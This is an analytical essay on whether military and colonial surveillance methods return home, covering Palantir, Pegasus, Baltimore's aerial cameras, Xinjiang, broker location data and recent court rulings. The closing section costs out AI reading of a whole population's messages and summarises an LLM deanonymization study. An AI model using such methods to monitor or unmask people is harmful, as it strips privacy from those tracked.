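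Palantir's main security product, Gotham, combines records from separate databases into linked objects such as people, phones, cars and addresses. An intelligence officer in Kandahar could enter the number of a phone found near a bomb and see who had called it, where the callers lived and whether they appeared in earlier reports. A detective in Los Angeles can do the same with a licence plate, and the company only has to connect different databases to make this possible.

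The Los Angeles police began using Palantir's software in 2009. The sociologist Sarah Brayne, who observed the department for her book *Predict and Surveil* (2020), found that the software's network diagrams included people who had had no contact with the police, because they were linked to someone who had. In New Orleans, Palantir provided its software for free from 2012 to help the police identify people likely to shoot someone or be shot. Because the city paid nothing, the council had no spending to approve. After The Verge reported the arrangement in February 2018, one council member said he doubted that any of his colleagues had known about it. The city let the arrangement lapse soon afterwards.

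Immigration enforcement is now the most contested domestic use. ICE has used Palantir's software since the early 2010s. One tool, FALCON-SA, links records across government and commercial databases, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. In April 2025 ICE gave the company $30 million under an existing contract to build a new platform, ImmigrationOS. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) lists three functions: finding and arresting people ICE prioritises for removal, tracking people who leave the country on their own, and organising deportations. That October, Jamison (2025) reported a $29.9 million task order to continue the work.

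The contract wording in OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir* ties the platform to two presidential orders, one called "Protecting the American People Against Invasion". So the government justified a domestic purchase in the language of foreign attack, much as Go's account of policing would predict.

In February 2026 the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, signed a much larger agreement with Palantir. It is worth up to $1 billion over five years, according to SiliconANGLE's *DHS awards Palantir up to $1B to deploy AI and data analytics* (2026), and it lets the department's agencies order Palantir's products without a separate competition each time. The official procurement record, FPDS (2026), lists it as a single award covering the whole department, with the explanation "Only One Source".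 The department will spend only what its agencies order. But an agency that wants the software no longer has to show that it is better than a rival product, which removes one of the few points at which an outsider might have asked what the agency wanted it for. Palantir also has a 2025 agreement with the US Army worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

Palantir tells critics that customers own and control their data, and that its software can restrict access and log every search. Those features could make the software safer than a system a police department built itself. But they protect people only if the customer turns them on and someone outside the team using the software reads the logs, as the Justice Department's auditors eventually did with the FBI's searches.

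The link from the CIA to ICE is easy to trace because both bought software from Palantir, but it is harder to show that domestic agencies would otherwise have gone without such software. In the 1990s, a British company, i2, was selling police a program for charting links between suspects. From 1997, researchers at the University of Arizona worked with the Tucson police, using Justice Department money, to build Coplink, a system that searched several police databases at once. Palantir probably gave American agencies a better product sooner, but they were already moving toward this kind of software.

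In *World Histories of Big Data Policing*, McQuade (2021) argues that data-driven policing as a whole grew out of the wars by which the United States gained and kept its global power. Coplink, which was built in Tucson, is also an awkward case for this argument. The argument can cover Coplink because McQuade counts campaigns at home as well as abroad among these "police-wars", but we can then learn little from it about whether foreign use mattered.

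### Aerial cameras from Iraq to Baltimore

Ross McNutt, an Air Force officer, led the development of Angel Fire, a camera system that the US military flew over Iraq from 2007. An aircraft circled above a city and photographed a wide area about once a second. If a bomb went off, analysts could run the images backwards and follow the bomber's car to the house it came from. After retiring, McNutt founded a company, Persistent Surveillance Systems, and offered police a civilian version.

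The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department tried the aerial surveillance system over Compton in 2012 without telling residents. Baltimore's police also began flights in secret, in January 2016, and the public learned of them from Bloomberg Businessweek that August. Two Texas philanthropists had paid for the Baltimore flights, so the police there, like those in New Orleans, got the equipment free and did not need a public vote to fund it.

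Before trying again, the Baltimore police held public meetings, and in April 2020 the city's spending board approved a six-month trial funded by the same donors. Planes photographed about 90 percent of the city in daylight. Each person appeared as a single pixel, the company kept most images for only 45 days, and the police could request them only when investigating serious crimes such as murder and armed robbery. A buyer can evidently add limits to a military product if people know about the purchase beforehand.

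A local activist group, Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle, sued. The police argued that nobody could recognise a person from one pixel, and that they couldn't follow anyone from one day to the next because the planes didn't fly at night. In June 2021 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland and four other states, ruled against the police by eight votes to seven. The majority reasoned that analysts could identify people by comparing the dots with data from street cameras and licence-plate readers, or by noticing which house a dot left every morning. The dissenters thought the aerial cameras allowed only short-term tracking in public places, and stressed that Baltimore had more than 300 murders a year.

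The flights had already ended in October 2020, and the city had cancelled the contract the following February, so the ruling stopped the police from using the images they still had and made the programme very hard to restart. Baltimore's system is the best example of a strict boomerang among these companies' products. The man who developed it for Iraq sold it to the police himself, and it is hard to imagine a city police force paying to invent it. However, the programme was small and lasted less than a year.

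### Pegasus

Pegasus is a program that takes over a mobile phone, sometimes without the owner touching anything. The operator can then read messages, including encrypted ones, and switch on the microphone. An Israeli company, NSO Group, has sold it to governments since about 2011. NSO says it vets its customers and that their contracts allow them to use Pegasus only against terrorism and serious crime. Israel's defence ministry must also approve each export.

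Neither check worked reliably. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported in 2017 that somebody had tried to infect the phones of Mexican journalists, lawyers and campaigners for a soft drink tax with Pegasus. Poland's anti-corruption bureau bought Pegasus the same year. Citizen Lab later found that an operator had broken into the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, an opposition politician, 33 times in 2019, while he was running his party's election campaign. After a change of government, Poland's prosecutor general counted 578 targets between 2017 and 2022. Some of them were probably real criminal suspects, but a government that buys the program for a good reason can later use it against other people.

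In 2021 a group of news organisations obtained a list of about 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's customers had selected as possible targets. NSO denied this. Being on the list does not prove that a phone was hacked, but Amnesty International examined 67 of the phones and found traces of NSO's Pegasus spyware, or of an attempt to install it, on 37. That November the US government put NSO on a trade blacklist. By then the FBI had bought a licence for Pegasus and tested it, but decided not to use it in investigations.

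Mexico and Poland did not develop Pegasus or use it on foreigners first, so their cases are function creep with an imported tool. Israel's case comes closer to the definition. In January 2022 the newspaper Calcalist alleged that Israeli police had used Pegasus on protest leaders and others without court orders. An official inquiry that year found no evidence of hacking without an order, but found that the police's spyware had collected more than the law allowed. This happened because the tool was built to take everything on a phone, while Israeli law let the police take only some of it. One would expect this problem when police use a product designed for foreign intelligence.

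### The Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang

Around 2016, the authorities in Xinjiang, a region of western China, introduced a police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The supplier was a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned company that makes military electronics. The platform gathers data from checkpoints, cameras, phone inspections and home visits, and flags people for investigation.

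For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained and reverse-engineered the app that officers use with the platform. The app prompts officers to investigate people who use an unusual amount of electricity, avoid the front door or have stopped using a phone. According to a leaked government bulletin, the platform produced 24,412 names in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of those people to "education and training", the government's term for its internment camps, and put 706 in criminal detention. China describes the campaign as a response to terrorism, and militants had killed dozens of people in attacks in 2014.

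Most of those detained were Chinese citizens from Muslim minorities, including Uyghurs and Kazakhs. Xinjiang could be described as a boomerang in two ways, though the evidence for both is thin. The first is that China may have built the technology for use against foreign armies and then turned it on its own citizens. The company's main business suggests this, as does the platform's name, which borrows a military term for combined operations. But there is no public evidence that the armed forces used an earlier version against anyone abroad.

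One can also see Uyghurs as outsiders, because the state rules them without the protections it gives the Han majority, much as France ruled Algerians. Xinjiang would then be the colony, and the boomerang would be the later spread of its methods to the rest of China. But at about the same time, police in eastern provinces were building their own databases to predict who would cause trouble, so tools and ideas probably moved in both directions. Xinjiang shows how far such a system can go when no court or legislature can stop it. It also shows that a contractor can carry military methods into policing without a free market.

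### How location data reaches an agency

Commercially available information is personal data, such as phone locations, that agencies buy from brokers instead of obtaining by court order. For example, a weather app with permission to use a phone's location may contain another company's code, which sends that company the phone's position and an advertising identifier several times an hour. The app may also send the position to an advertising exchange, where dozens of companies see it while they bid to show the user an advert, and the losing bidders can keep it. Brokers buy these records, combine them and sell access. An official can then draw a shape on a map and see every phone in the data that was there on a given day. The records carry no names, but the owner of a phone that spends each night at one address and each day at another is easy to identify.

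The US military buys this data too. Just Security describes press reports that Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and that several branches of the military paid for a database of internet traffic that grew by over 100 billion records a day. The Defense Intelligence Agency has admitted buying phone location data that includes Americans' phones. It told Congress in 2021 that it stored the Americans' data separately and had searched it five times in two and a half years, which suggests that an agency can choose to limit its own searches. The Pentagon has not disclosed how much data it buys, and it does not count the purchases as mass domestic surveillance. That definition mattered in its later dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

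Advertisers created the market for phone location data, so its use by government is mostly function creep, but the tools for searching it have more of a military history. In *Means of Control* (2024), the journalist Byron Tau describes how a defence contractor, PlanetRisk, used advertising data in 2016 to follow phones from American bases to a special forces outpost in Syria, and how military customers then grew more interested. By 2018 immigration and border agencies were buying similar products. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2023 that ICE, CBP and the Secret Service had all used phone location data without first completing the privacy reviews required by law.

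### What *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* require

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so police usually need a warrant to search in a criminal investigation. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that this protection does not cover information people voluntarily give to a company, such as the cheques they write or the numbers they dial. This rule is called the third-party doctrine, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court refused to extend it to phone location records. Police investigating a string of robberies had ordered a phone company to hand over a week of a suspect's location records without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search, because the records gave such a complete picture of his movements and because nobody can live a normal life without carrying a phone.

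The Supreme Court extended that protection to shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a warrant for Google's records of every phone within 150 metres around that time. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then longer records for nine of them, and finally the identities of three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, but the Court disagreed. Google's records placed a phone to within about 20 metres every two minutes, and even a short stretch could reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. Police therefore generally need a warrant to make a company hand over such records, except in emergencies. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether this warrant was valid.

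Agencies argue that these rulings cover only data that the government forces a company to hand over. They say that brokers sell willingly, and that it would be odd to forbid the FBI to buy records that a marketing firm or a foreign government can buy. One sentence in *Chatrie* helps their case. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that police intrude on privacy "when they demand the information".

But elsewhere in the opinion she wrote of police who "acquire" or access it. Her main reasons were that location records are extremely revealing and that phone users do not really choose to share them. Both apply equally to records an agency has bought. She also rejected the idea that people who use their phones in ordinary ways are sharing information that companies can then freely pass to the government. The agencies' reading therefore fits her reasoning poorly, although it is consistent with the facts of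 the two cases.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have treated the records as Chatrie's property, partly because Google's terms called them the user's own information and promised to protect them. Under that approach, users of an app whose terms allow it to sell their data might have less protection.

No court has settled the question, according to Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026). NACDL, the American criminal defence lawyers' association, advises its members that *Chatrie* could help limit data purchases from brokers. But a defendant first has to find out that investigators used bought data, and investigators have little reason to mention the data if it only gave them a lead.

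*Chatrie* also affects aerial cameras. It undermines the Baltimore dissenters' point that the tracking was brief, but the Court stressed that phones go with their owners into private homes, where no plane can see. A city could argue that cameras limited to streets are different. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* considers it illogical to protect people inside a clinic or church while letting the government track everyone who walks in and out. I'd be surprised if that settled it, since

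 courts have long let police follow people on public roads.

### Bills to restrict purchases

In 2024 the intelligence agencies adopted a common policy for commercially available information. It calls for extra protection for "sensitive" data, such as data containing a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal details or showing their pattern of life over time. Just Security objects that the policy does not list location tracking as sensitive and lets each agency decide what is substantial and which safeguards to apply.

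Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, argues that agencies' bulk purchases of records also undermine a ban Congress passed in 2015, after the phone records programme came to light. The ban covers bulk collection of Americans' records under FISA. Agencies do not use FISA to buy records, so the ban does not apply to those purchases.

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped federal agencies from buying location records and other sensitive data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, with support from both parties, but the Senate never took it up. The Biden administration opposed it, arguing that foreign governments and private companies could still buy the same data. Limiting federal purchases would still matter because federal agencies, unlike foreign governments, can arrest people in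 the United States. The administration's objection is a fair point about privacy in general, and a reason to regulate data brokers as well.

Several bills in the current Congress would close the gap. ModernAction's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* describes one that would restrict data purchases while renewing Section 702 until April 2030. In April the bill was in a Senate committee with no vote scheduled. A senator who supports another bill, the SAFE Act, said in a speech published by GovInfo that Homeland Security had reportedly used purchased data to track protesters in real time.

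Reformers have tied limits on data purchases to Section 702 because Congress has a strong reason to pass a law on it, but this has also exposed them to unrelated disputes. On 5 June 2026 the Senate voted 47 to 52 against moving ahead with renewal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Fails to Advance Spy Powers Tool Before Leaving DC* (2026). The Democrats were objecting to Pulte's appointment, so we can infer little from the vote about support for the limits. If supporters of Section 702 renew it unchanged in the defence bill this month, reformers will lose their best chance of forcing a vote on data brokers until it next expires.

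## How strong the historical evidence is

Most writers on the boomerang effect study methods that were used abroad and then brought home. Such cases are easier to study because a fingerprint bureau in London leaves records, while a colonial practice that nobody proposed for London does not. But these cases alone can't show how often methods used abroad are brought home.

### Counting the methods that stayed abroad

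Coyne and Hall's book concludes that a commitment to liberty means giving up the benefits of foreign intervention. Courteney O'Connor, who reviewed it for a London School of Economics blog, found its four case studies so persuasive that she called this conclusion a truism. Four cases of tools coming home cannot support that much confidence, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a researcher lists 400 pairings of a state with a coercive method it might have used, such as France with fingerprinting. For each one she records whether the state used the method abroad, and whether it was using the method on its own population 30 years later. She finds the following (every number is made up):

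| | In use at home 30 years later | Not in use at home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used abroad first | 22 | 78 | 100 |
| Not used abroad | 42 | 258 | 300 |
| Total | 64 | 336 | 400 |

Of the 100 methods that states used abroad, 22 were later used at home. A historian could fill a long book with accurate accounts of those 22 cases, but the rate would still be only 22 percent. States also ended up using at home 14 percent of the other methods, which they had never tried abroad. If the two groups are otherwise alike, about 14 of the 100 methods used abroad would have been used at home anyway, so the foreign use accounts for only about eight of the 22 cases.

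If we start from practices at home and trace them back, as Coyne and Hall did, we instead find that 22 of the 64 methods in use at home, or about a third, were used abroad earlier. That share would be the same whether 78 methods had stayed abroad or 7,800, so it doesn't measure how often methods used abroad are later used at home.

The count of returns is probably too low as well. The NSA's watch lists ran for years before anyone outside the government knew about them, and without the Senate's investigation, historians might now think that no such return had happened. The record therefore misses both returns and non-returns, and nobody knows which gap is larger.

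Anyone filling in such a table would also have to decide in advance how long to wait for a method to return and what counts as one method. O'Connor notes that boomerang effects may take anywhere from months to decades to appear, so without a deadline, a method that has stayed abroad can always be described as one that hasn't returned yet. The number of returns also depends on how methods are divided. A researcher who splits a returned interrogation routine into five techniques would count five returns, while a colleague who treats it as a single method would count one.

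There does not appear to be any cross-national test of whether states that fight or rule abroad police their own people differently from states that don't. Go's statistical study in the American Journal of Sociology cannot show this because it compares police departments within one country. Recent academic work has mostly refined the boomerang concept. For example, *Imperial Boomerangs*, by Grabert, Kotzur and Salehi, develops a framework for tracing boomerangs across countries and periods, and illustrates it with a single site in Berlin.

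### Methods that began at home

Schrader objects to the image of the boomerang because it suggests that Americans developed techniques abroad and then brought them back. His book *Badges Without Borders* (2019) is about the Office of Public Safety, through which the US government advised police in more than 50 countries during the Cold War. Byron Engle, who ran the office and whom Gilman describes in *The Chickens of Empire Come Home to Roost* as the book's main protagonist, had come up through the Kansas City police. Engle's advisers taught foreign police much of what American police already did. Schrader told Berger, in *The Imperial History of US Policing*, that those practices had grown out of slavery, the settlers' killing of native peoples, labour repression and Jim Crow, the segregation laws of the American South.

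The experience abroad then shaped policing at home. From 1968 a new federal agency, the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration (LEAA), gave American police money, equipment and technical advice, much as the Office of Public Safety did for foreign police, and some of the same people dealt with both. Nisa, Agee and colleagues (2023) discuss the book with Schrader in *Roundtable Review 14-8*, where Nisa compares the exchange between foreign and domestic policing to a double helix. Morefield, in *Beyond boomerang*, calls the relationship "fugal", after the musical form in which several voices take up the same theme.

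In *Colonial Lives of the Carceral Archipelago* (2021), Axster, Danewid and colleagues trace policing further back, to the enclosure of common land in Europe, which left mobile, landless poor people for the authorities to control, and to slave patrols and the American frontier. They quote the political scientist Alison Howell's remark that "war has always been at home in America". Axster and Danewid returned to the argument in a December 2025 article in *International Studies Quarterly*, subtitled "Beyond the Imperial Boomerang".

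Higate also relies on Howell in his main criticism of Go's *Policing Empires*. He thinks Go uses "militarization" as a catch-all for any military hardware or attitude the police adopt, and so implies that the police were peaceful until the military corrupted them. Miller objects more mildly, preferring "imperial feedback", a term Go also offers, because officials modify a method each time it moves.

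Historians of colonialism have a version of the same dispute. In *Colonial policing* (2012), Martin Thomas describes a school of thought that colonial governments invented no forms of repression, and only rearranged those they had imported from the mother country or from other colonies. Forced labour in French West Africa partly fits this view, because colonial administrators took a duty that existed in France and made it much heavier. Under a system called *prestation*, they could make any able-bodied African over fifteen work on roads, bridges and irrigation channels for up to twelve days a year. A law of 1836 had already obliged villagers in France to work on local roads for up to three days a year or pay instead.

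These critics are right about many origins. The boomerang claim can still hold, because it covers any method that the state substantially refined on outsiders, wherever the method began. Coyne and Hall's torture chapter includes the case of Jon Burge, a soldier who joined the Chicago police after Vietnam and used a torture called "the Vietnam Special". His detectives tortured more than 100 suspects, most of them Black, between the 1970s and the early 1990s. Some of the suspects described electric shocks from a hand-cranked box, and American soldiers had given prisoners in Vietnam shocks from field telephones. But guards at a prison farm in Arkansas were also giving shocks in the 1960s, with a device made from an old crank telephone. Vietnam is the most likely place for Burge to have learned the method, though other Americans had evidently learned it elsewhere.

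Howell claims that American police have been at war with part of the population from the start. This is harder to test than the view Howell criticises, because no discovery about a particular weapon could count for or against it. Even if slave patrols were as violent as any colonial force, historians can still ask when a city's police first bought tear gas, and from whom.

### COINTELPRO and the Stasi

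Between 1956 and 1971, the FBI ran more than 2,300 secret operations to disrupt political groups under a programme called COINTELPRO. It first targeted the Communist Party, and later the Ku Klux Klan, Black organisations and the student left. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, told employers about people's politics and spread false rumours that members were informers. In 1964 the bureau sent Martin Luther King a letter that he took as urging him to kill himself.

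William Sullivan, who had been in charge of the FBI's intelligence work, testified in the Church Committee's hearings that the bureau had used methods like COINTELPRO's against Soviet agents, and that the same techniques were then "brought home against any organization against which we were targeted." His account complicates the common view that COINTELPRO didn't depend on methods first tried on foreign enemies, because a domestic agency designed it for use on Americans. But the fight against Soviet agents took place largely inside the United States and required no colony or overseas war. The FBI also had domestic examples to learn from, because private detectives had been infiltrating American unions since the 1870s.

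East Germany is a cleaner counterexample, because its surveillance methods were used at home before they went abroad. The country had no colonies and fought no foreign wars, yet by 1989 its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and many more informers. The Stasi learned its methods from Soviet advisers, whose own service had used them mostly on Soviet citizens. It later passed some of that knowledge on to other countries. Schrader, in his reply to his reviewers, cites research on a Stasi mission to North Vietnam.

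In the 1970s the Stasi adopted a policy called *Zersetzung*, or decomposition, which included anonymous letters, rumours about informers and interference in people's jobs and marriages. This was very close to what the FBI had been doing. Nobody thinks that either service trained the other, which is a good reason to distrust claims that one agency's methods came from another's just because they look alike.

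Both cases show that a state can become repressive without practicing abroad first, but neither refutes the claim that foreign use makes domestic use more likely. They also belong in the second row of the invented table, among methods that states used at home without first trying them abroad. If there were many cases like the Stasi, we could attribute less of an effect to foreign use.

### Weapons and practices that stayed abroad

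In the 1920s the Royal Air Force kept order in Iraq partly by bombing the villages of people who defied the government. No British government did this to a British town, where the victims would have been voters and there was also little to gain. Officials in Iraq favoured bombing because it was cheaper than keeping garrisons in remote country, but in Britain the police could reach almost anyone by road.

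An American city once did something similar. In May 1985 Philadelphia police dropped a bomb from a helicopter on a house occupied by MOVE, a Black liberation and animal rights group, killing eleven people, several of them children. Higate points out that Go leaves this attack out. The fire destroyed about 60 houses, an official commission condemned the decision, and no American police force seems to have repeated it. The case is hard to classify, because one bombing in a century hardly amounts to adopting the method, but it isn't a clear example of a method that never came home either.

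French West Africa gives a better idea of what keeps such tools from being used at home. Besides calling up labour, officials there could fine or jail Africans without trial under a code called the *indigénat*. France never applied the code to its citizens at home. It also exempted the original inhabitants of four towns in Senegal, who had political rights that other Africans lacked. Administrators therefore had to treat one group of Africans differently from the rest within the same colony, which suggests that legal status mattered more than distance. Having rights did not necessarily lead people to support those without them. Blaise Diagne, who represented the four towns in the French parliament and had won his constituents fuller citizenship, defended forced labour before the International Labour Organization in 1931.

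Coyne and Hall also predict that openly violent methods will meet more resistance. CBP adopted the Predator drone without its missiles. In 2016 Dallas police did use a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. But when San Francisco's board of supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police there use robots in this way, protesters objected and the board reversed itself a week later, which fits the prediction.

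Their companion prediction, that covert methods easily come into use at home, is harder to check. There is no evidence that the NSA ever recorded domestic American calls in bulk, as it did calls in the Bahamas, and the law clearly forbids it. The FBI decided against using Pegasus. Both look like covert tools that were kept out of domestic use. But the public knows about them only through leaks and reporters, and might not know if a similar tool were being used at home.

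Lack of money can also delay the use of a method for years after the idea arrives. Schrader argues that counterinsurgency theory helped produce "broken windows" policing, in which police crack down on minor disorder because they expect it to lead to serious crime. Agee asks why, in that case, police took nearly thirty years to put it into practice, and answers that it needs a great many officers, whom cities could not pay for. After inflation, Philadelphia's police budget in 1994 was only three-quarters of what it had been in 1978, and the force lost a fifth of its officers between 1979 and 1994. Chiefs who wanted to move desk officers onto patrol faced grievances and lawsuits from the police unions. The 1994 federal crime act paid for new officers, but Philadelphia still did not adopt broken windows policing until the end of the decade.

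Schrader largely accepts this, and warns against confusing the origins of a policy with its application. The link to counterinsurgency consists of shared ideas, and no one can trace a single route from Saigon to Philadelphia. But the budget figures are solid evidence about what limits a method that depends on labour. Police officers cost money every year, and they can refuse to cooperate.

### Returns that governments later ended

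The British army's interrogation training is one of the best-documented cases of methods used abroad coming home, and one of the most quickly reversed. Interrogators in several British colonies had hooded prisoners, made them stand against walls for hours, played loud noise at them and deprived them of sleep, food and drink. In April 1971 army instructors taught these "five techniques" to police from Northern Ireland at a seminar. That August the police and army began using them on suspected IRA members, fourteen men in all. After newspapers reported the treatment and members of an official inquiry disagreed about it, the prime minister, Edward Heath, banned the techniques in March 1972.

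The ban seems to have held in Northern Ireland but not elsewhere. In 2003 British soldiers in Basra hooded an Iraqi hotel receptionist, Baha Mousa, and forced him into stress positions. He died after two days of beatings. A public inquiry found in 2011 that the Ministry of Defence had failed to keep Heath's ban in its training and doctrine, so many soldiers had never heard of it.

American reversals have a similar weakness. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records under Section 215, and in 1974 it banned most American aid to foreign police, which closed the Office of Public Safety. But according to Nisa and colleagues, the CIA, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the government's aid agency then kept advising foreign police in the name of the war on drugs. Private security companies grew quickly in the same years, partly because Congress could see less of what they did, and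 former advisers were ready to take the work.

These cases count against the idea of a ratchet, in which the state never gives up a power it has gained. But in each case a journalist, a leaker or a committee first made the method public, so the record of reversals is just as selective as the record of returns. Nobody can list the methods that officials quietly dropped because they didn't work, or those that continue because no one has found out.

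### One threat behind both uses

The hardest objection to answer is that foreign and domestic use may have the same cause. A government that fears communists, for example, may fight them abroad and spy on them at home, and would have done the second even without the first. The invented numbers can show what this would do to the evidence. Suppose the researcher now divides her 400 pairings according to whether the state felt seriously threatened at the time:

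| | Used abroad first | Not used abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened states | 18 of 60 in use at home (30%) | 18 of 60 in use at home (30%) |
| Other states | 4 of 40 in use at home (10%) | 24 of 240 in use at home (10%) |

The totals are the same as before, but the effect of foreign use has disappeared. Methods used abroad had looked more likely to return only because threatened states were more inclined to use such methods both abroad and at home. The eight extra cases would be the result of fear, not foreign use.

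Schrader's history contains a good deal of evidence that the foreign and domestic programmes had a common cause. In Agee's summary, American officials after 1945 expected economic modernisation to cause disorder both in poor countries and in poor American neighbourhoods, and they started parallel programmes to contain it. Schrader told Berger that counterinsurgency experts compared Harlem with Saigon and feared that Cuba, China and the Soviet Union would send help to Black organisations. If officials saw the same enemy in both places, their wish to control Harlem need not have come from their experience in Saigon.

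Reviewers of Go's book suggest other common causes. Higate thinks Go says too little about class and capitalism, since police in both the colonies and Europe protected property and disciplined workers. Thomas's work supports the colonial half of this, finding that colonial police between the wars served the needs of export producers as well as fighting rebels. In a 2025 German-language review, Jakob Zollmann recalls Eugen Weber's comparison between how the French state took control of rural Brittany and what it was doing in North Africa. Since the two happened at the same time, neither had to be the source of the other.

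Timing and detail can help separate the explanations. If a shared threat fully explains the domestic use, foreign and domestic use should begin at about the same time, and the domestic version need not show any trace of the foreign one. If the method travelled, it should appear abroad first and arrive with details too specific to have been invented twice. Edward Henry's fingerprint files, with their 1,024 pigeonholes, clearly meet this test, but the general spread of harsh policing does not. *The Imperial Boomerang* (2026), an essay in *Critical Studies on Security*, calls Israel and Palestine the laboratory where states refine techniques of control before exporting them again, which would also have to be shown for each technique.

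Both explanations often hold. Fear of unrest led the Army to ask about protesters in 1967, but the NSA could supply their messages only because it was already intercepting foreign communications. Cutting back American intervention abroad, as Coyne and Hall propose, would therefore leave much of the motive for domestic surveillance in place, though it could leave officials with fewer means.

### What the record supports

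All four routes exist, and each has at least one case with names, dates and documents. In several cases, the foreign use plainly brought the method home sooner or determined its form. Methods have come home fastest when officials could easily redirect something that already existed, such as intercepted telegrams or surplus trucks, and when they believed that some residents were working with a foreign enemy. Methods have stayed abroad, or arrived late, when they needed many extra staff, when the likely victims had votes and lawyers, or when there was no use for them at home. These are tendencies drawn from a modest number of cases, most of them American, British or French, and several of the conditions usually occur together.

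This evidence doesn't show how often military tools come to be used at home, so it can't support a claim that a new one will almost certainly reach the police, or that it probably won't. For better estimates, researchers would need to choose a list of methods in advance, such as every interrogation technique in an army's manuals for a given year, and record what happened to each over the next few decades, both in countries that had fought abroad and in countries that had not. They could do much of this work with open archives, but it would be slow, and for secret surveillance programmes it would still miss whatever the agencies have not released.

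## What AI changes: watching without analysts, force without soldiers

Methods used abroad have tended to stay there when using them at home would have taken many extra staff. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, weaken that obstacle. They can do much of the reading and sorting that intelligence agencies used to need analysts for, and machines may one day do the work of soldiers.

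Most older intelligence tools needed adapting for domestic use. A list of Pashto keywords finds nothing in English emails, and a linguist with ten years' experience of Russian military slang would be slow to follow a Chicago street gang. But a model that summarises intercepted Arabic messages can already summarise English ones, because its training covered both languages. An agency may only have to connect another database or change a sentence in the model's instructions to use it for domestic work. No veteran has to bring the skill home, copying the software costs almost nothing, and the supplier may already sell to domestic agencies.

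The same generality makes it hard to apply the strict definition of a boomerang to a frontier model. In May 2026, according to Just Security, the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their AI on its classified networks. These companies built their models mainly for office workers, programmers and the general public. If a police force buys the ordinary product, it is using a common technology, much like a small drone. The strict definition fits better if the police get something an agency added for use against foreigners, such as extra training on intercepted messages, a tested set of instructions for mapping a network of suspects, or a link to an intelligence database. Those additions are less visible than an armoured truck, and perhaps nobody outside the agency knows they exist.

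### The price of reading everyone's messages

Suppose an agency already holds the messages of 100,000 people, about as many civilians as the US Army kept files on during the Vietnam War. Each person sends and receives a total of 50 messages a day, and each message is 30 tokens long. AI companies bill by the token, which is roughly three-quarters of an English word. If a model reads every message and writes a 200-token note about each person every day, it reads 100,000 × 50 × 30 = 150 million tokens a day and writes 20 million.

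Since 1 December 2026, Google Cloud has charged $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million tokens written for Gemini 4 Argon, Google's flagship model. The reading costs $600 a day and the writing $400, or $365,000 a year in total.

The daily messages come to about 112 million words. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so to do the same reading with people, the agency would need about 940 readers every day of the year, or some 1,500 employees if each works 230 days. At $100,000 a year each, they would cost about 400 times as much as the model.

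A government with less exacting standards could use a cheaper model. Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026), a software vendor's guide, lists Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written. With the same assumptions, the yearly bills are:

| Model | 100,000 people | 340 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | $365,000 | $1.2 billion |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $8,400 | $29 million |

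The right-hand column covers roughly the population of the United States. An agency could also run the cheap model on everyone and Argon on the 1 percent it finds most interesting, for about $41 million. With the Stasi's ratio of full-time staff to inhabitants, an agency in the United States today would have 1.9 million full-time employees.

The message volume is a guess, and the bill rises in proportion to it. Longer reasoning would also raise the bill, because Google charges for reasoning tokens as output. Another 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each person would triple Argon's bill. Secure computers, storage and collection would cost extra. Officials would still have to act on the notes, and the Army's agents also did things a language model cannot, such as joining a march or befriending its organisers.

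These corrections don't change the main result, because a large state could afford even ten times the estimated cost. The expensive and difficult part is now obtaining the messages, and for a government that can already intercept them, the main obstacles are legal. Rules that worked partly because nobody had time to read everything are now weaker.

### Naming people and guessing their politics

Messages are more useful to an agency if it can tell who wrote them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to match 987 people's LinkedIn profiles with their accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The researchers first removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. A model then summarised what each account revealed about its owner, and software picked the 100 most similar candidates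 out of about 89,000. Stronger models chose the best match and estimated how likely it was to be right.

When Lermen and colleagues required 99 percent of matches to be correct, the system still found 45 percent of the people, compared with 0.1 percent for an older matching method. When they required only 90 percent to be correct, the share found fell slowly as the number of candidates grew, from 68 percent among 1,000 candidates to 55 percent among 89,000. They project about 27 percent among 100 million candidates, but this extrapolates far beyond anything they tested.

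They also let an AI agent search the open web for the owners of 338 disguised accounts. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. The search cost $1 to $4 per account. All these people had once linked their forum account to their real name, so they were probably easier to find than people trying to hide.

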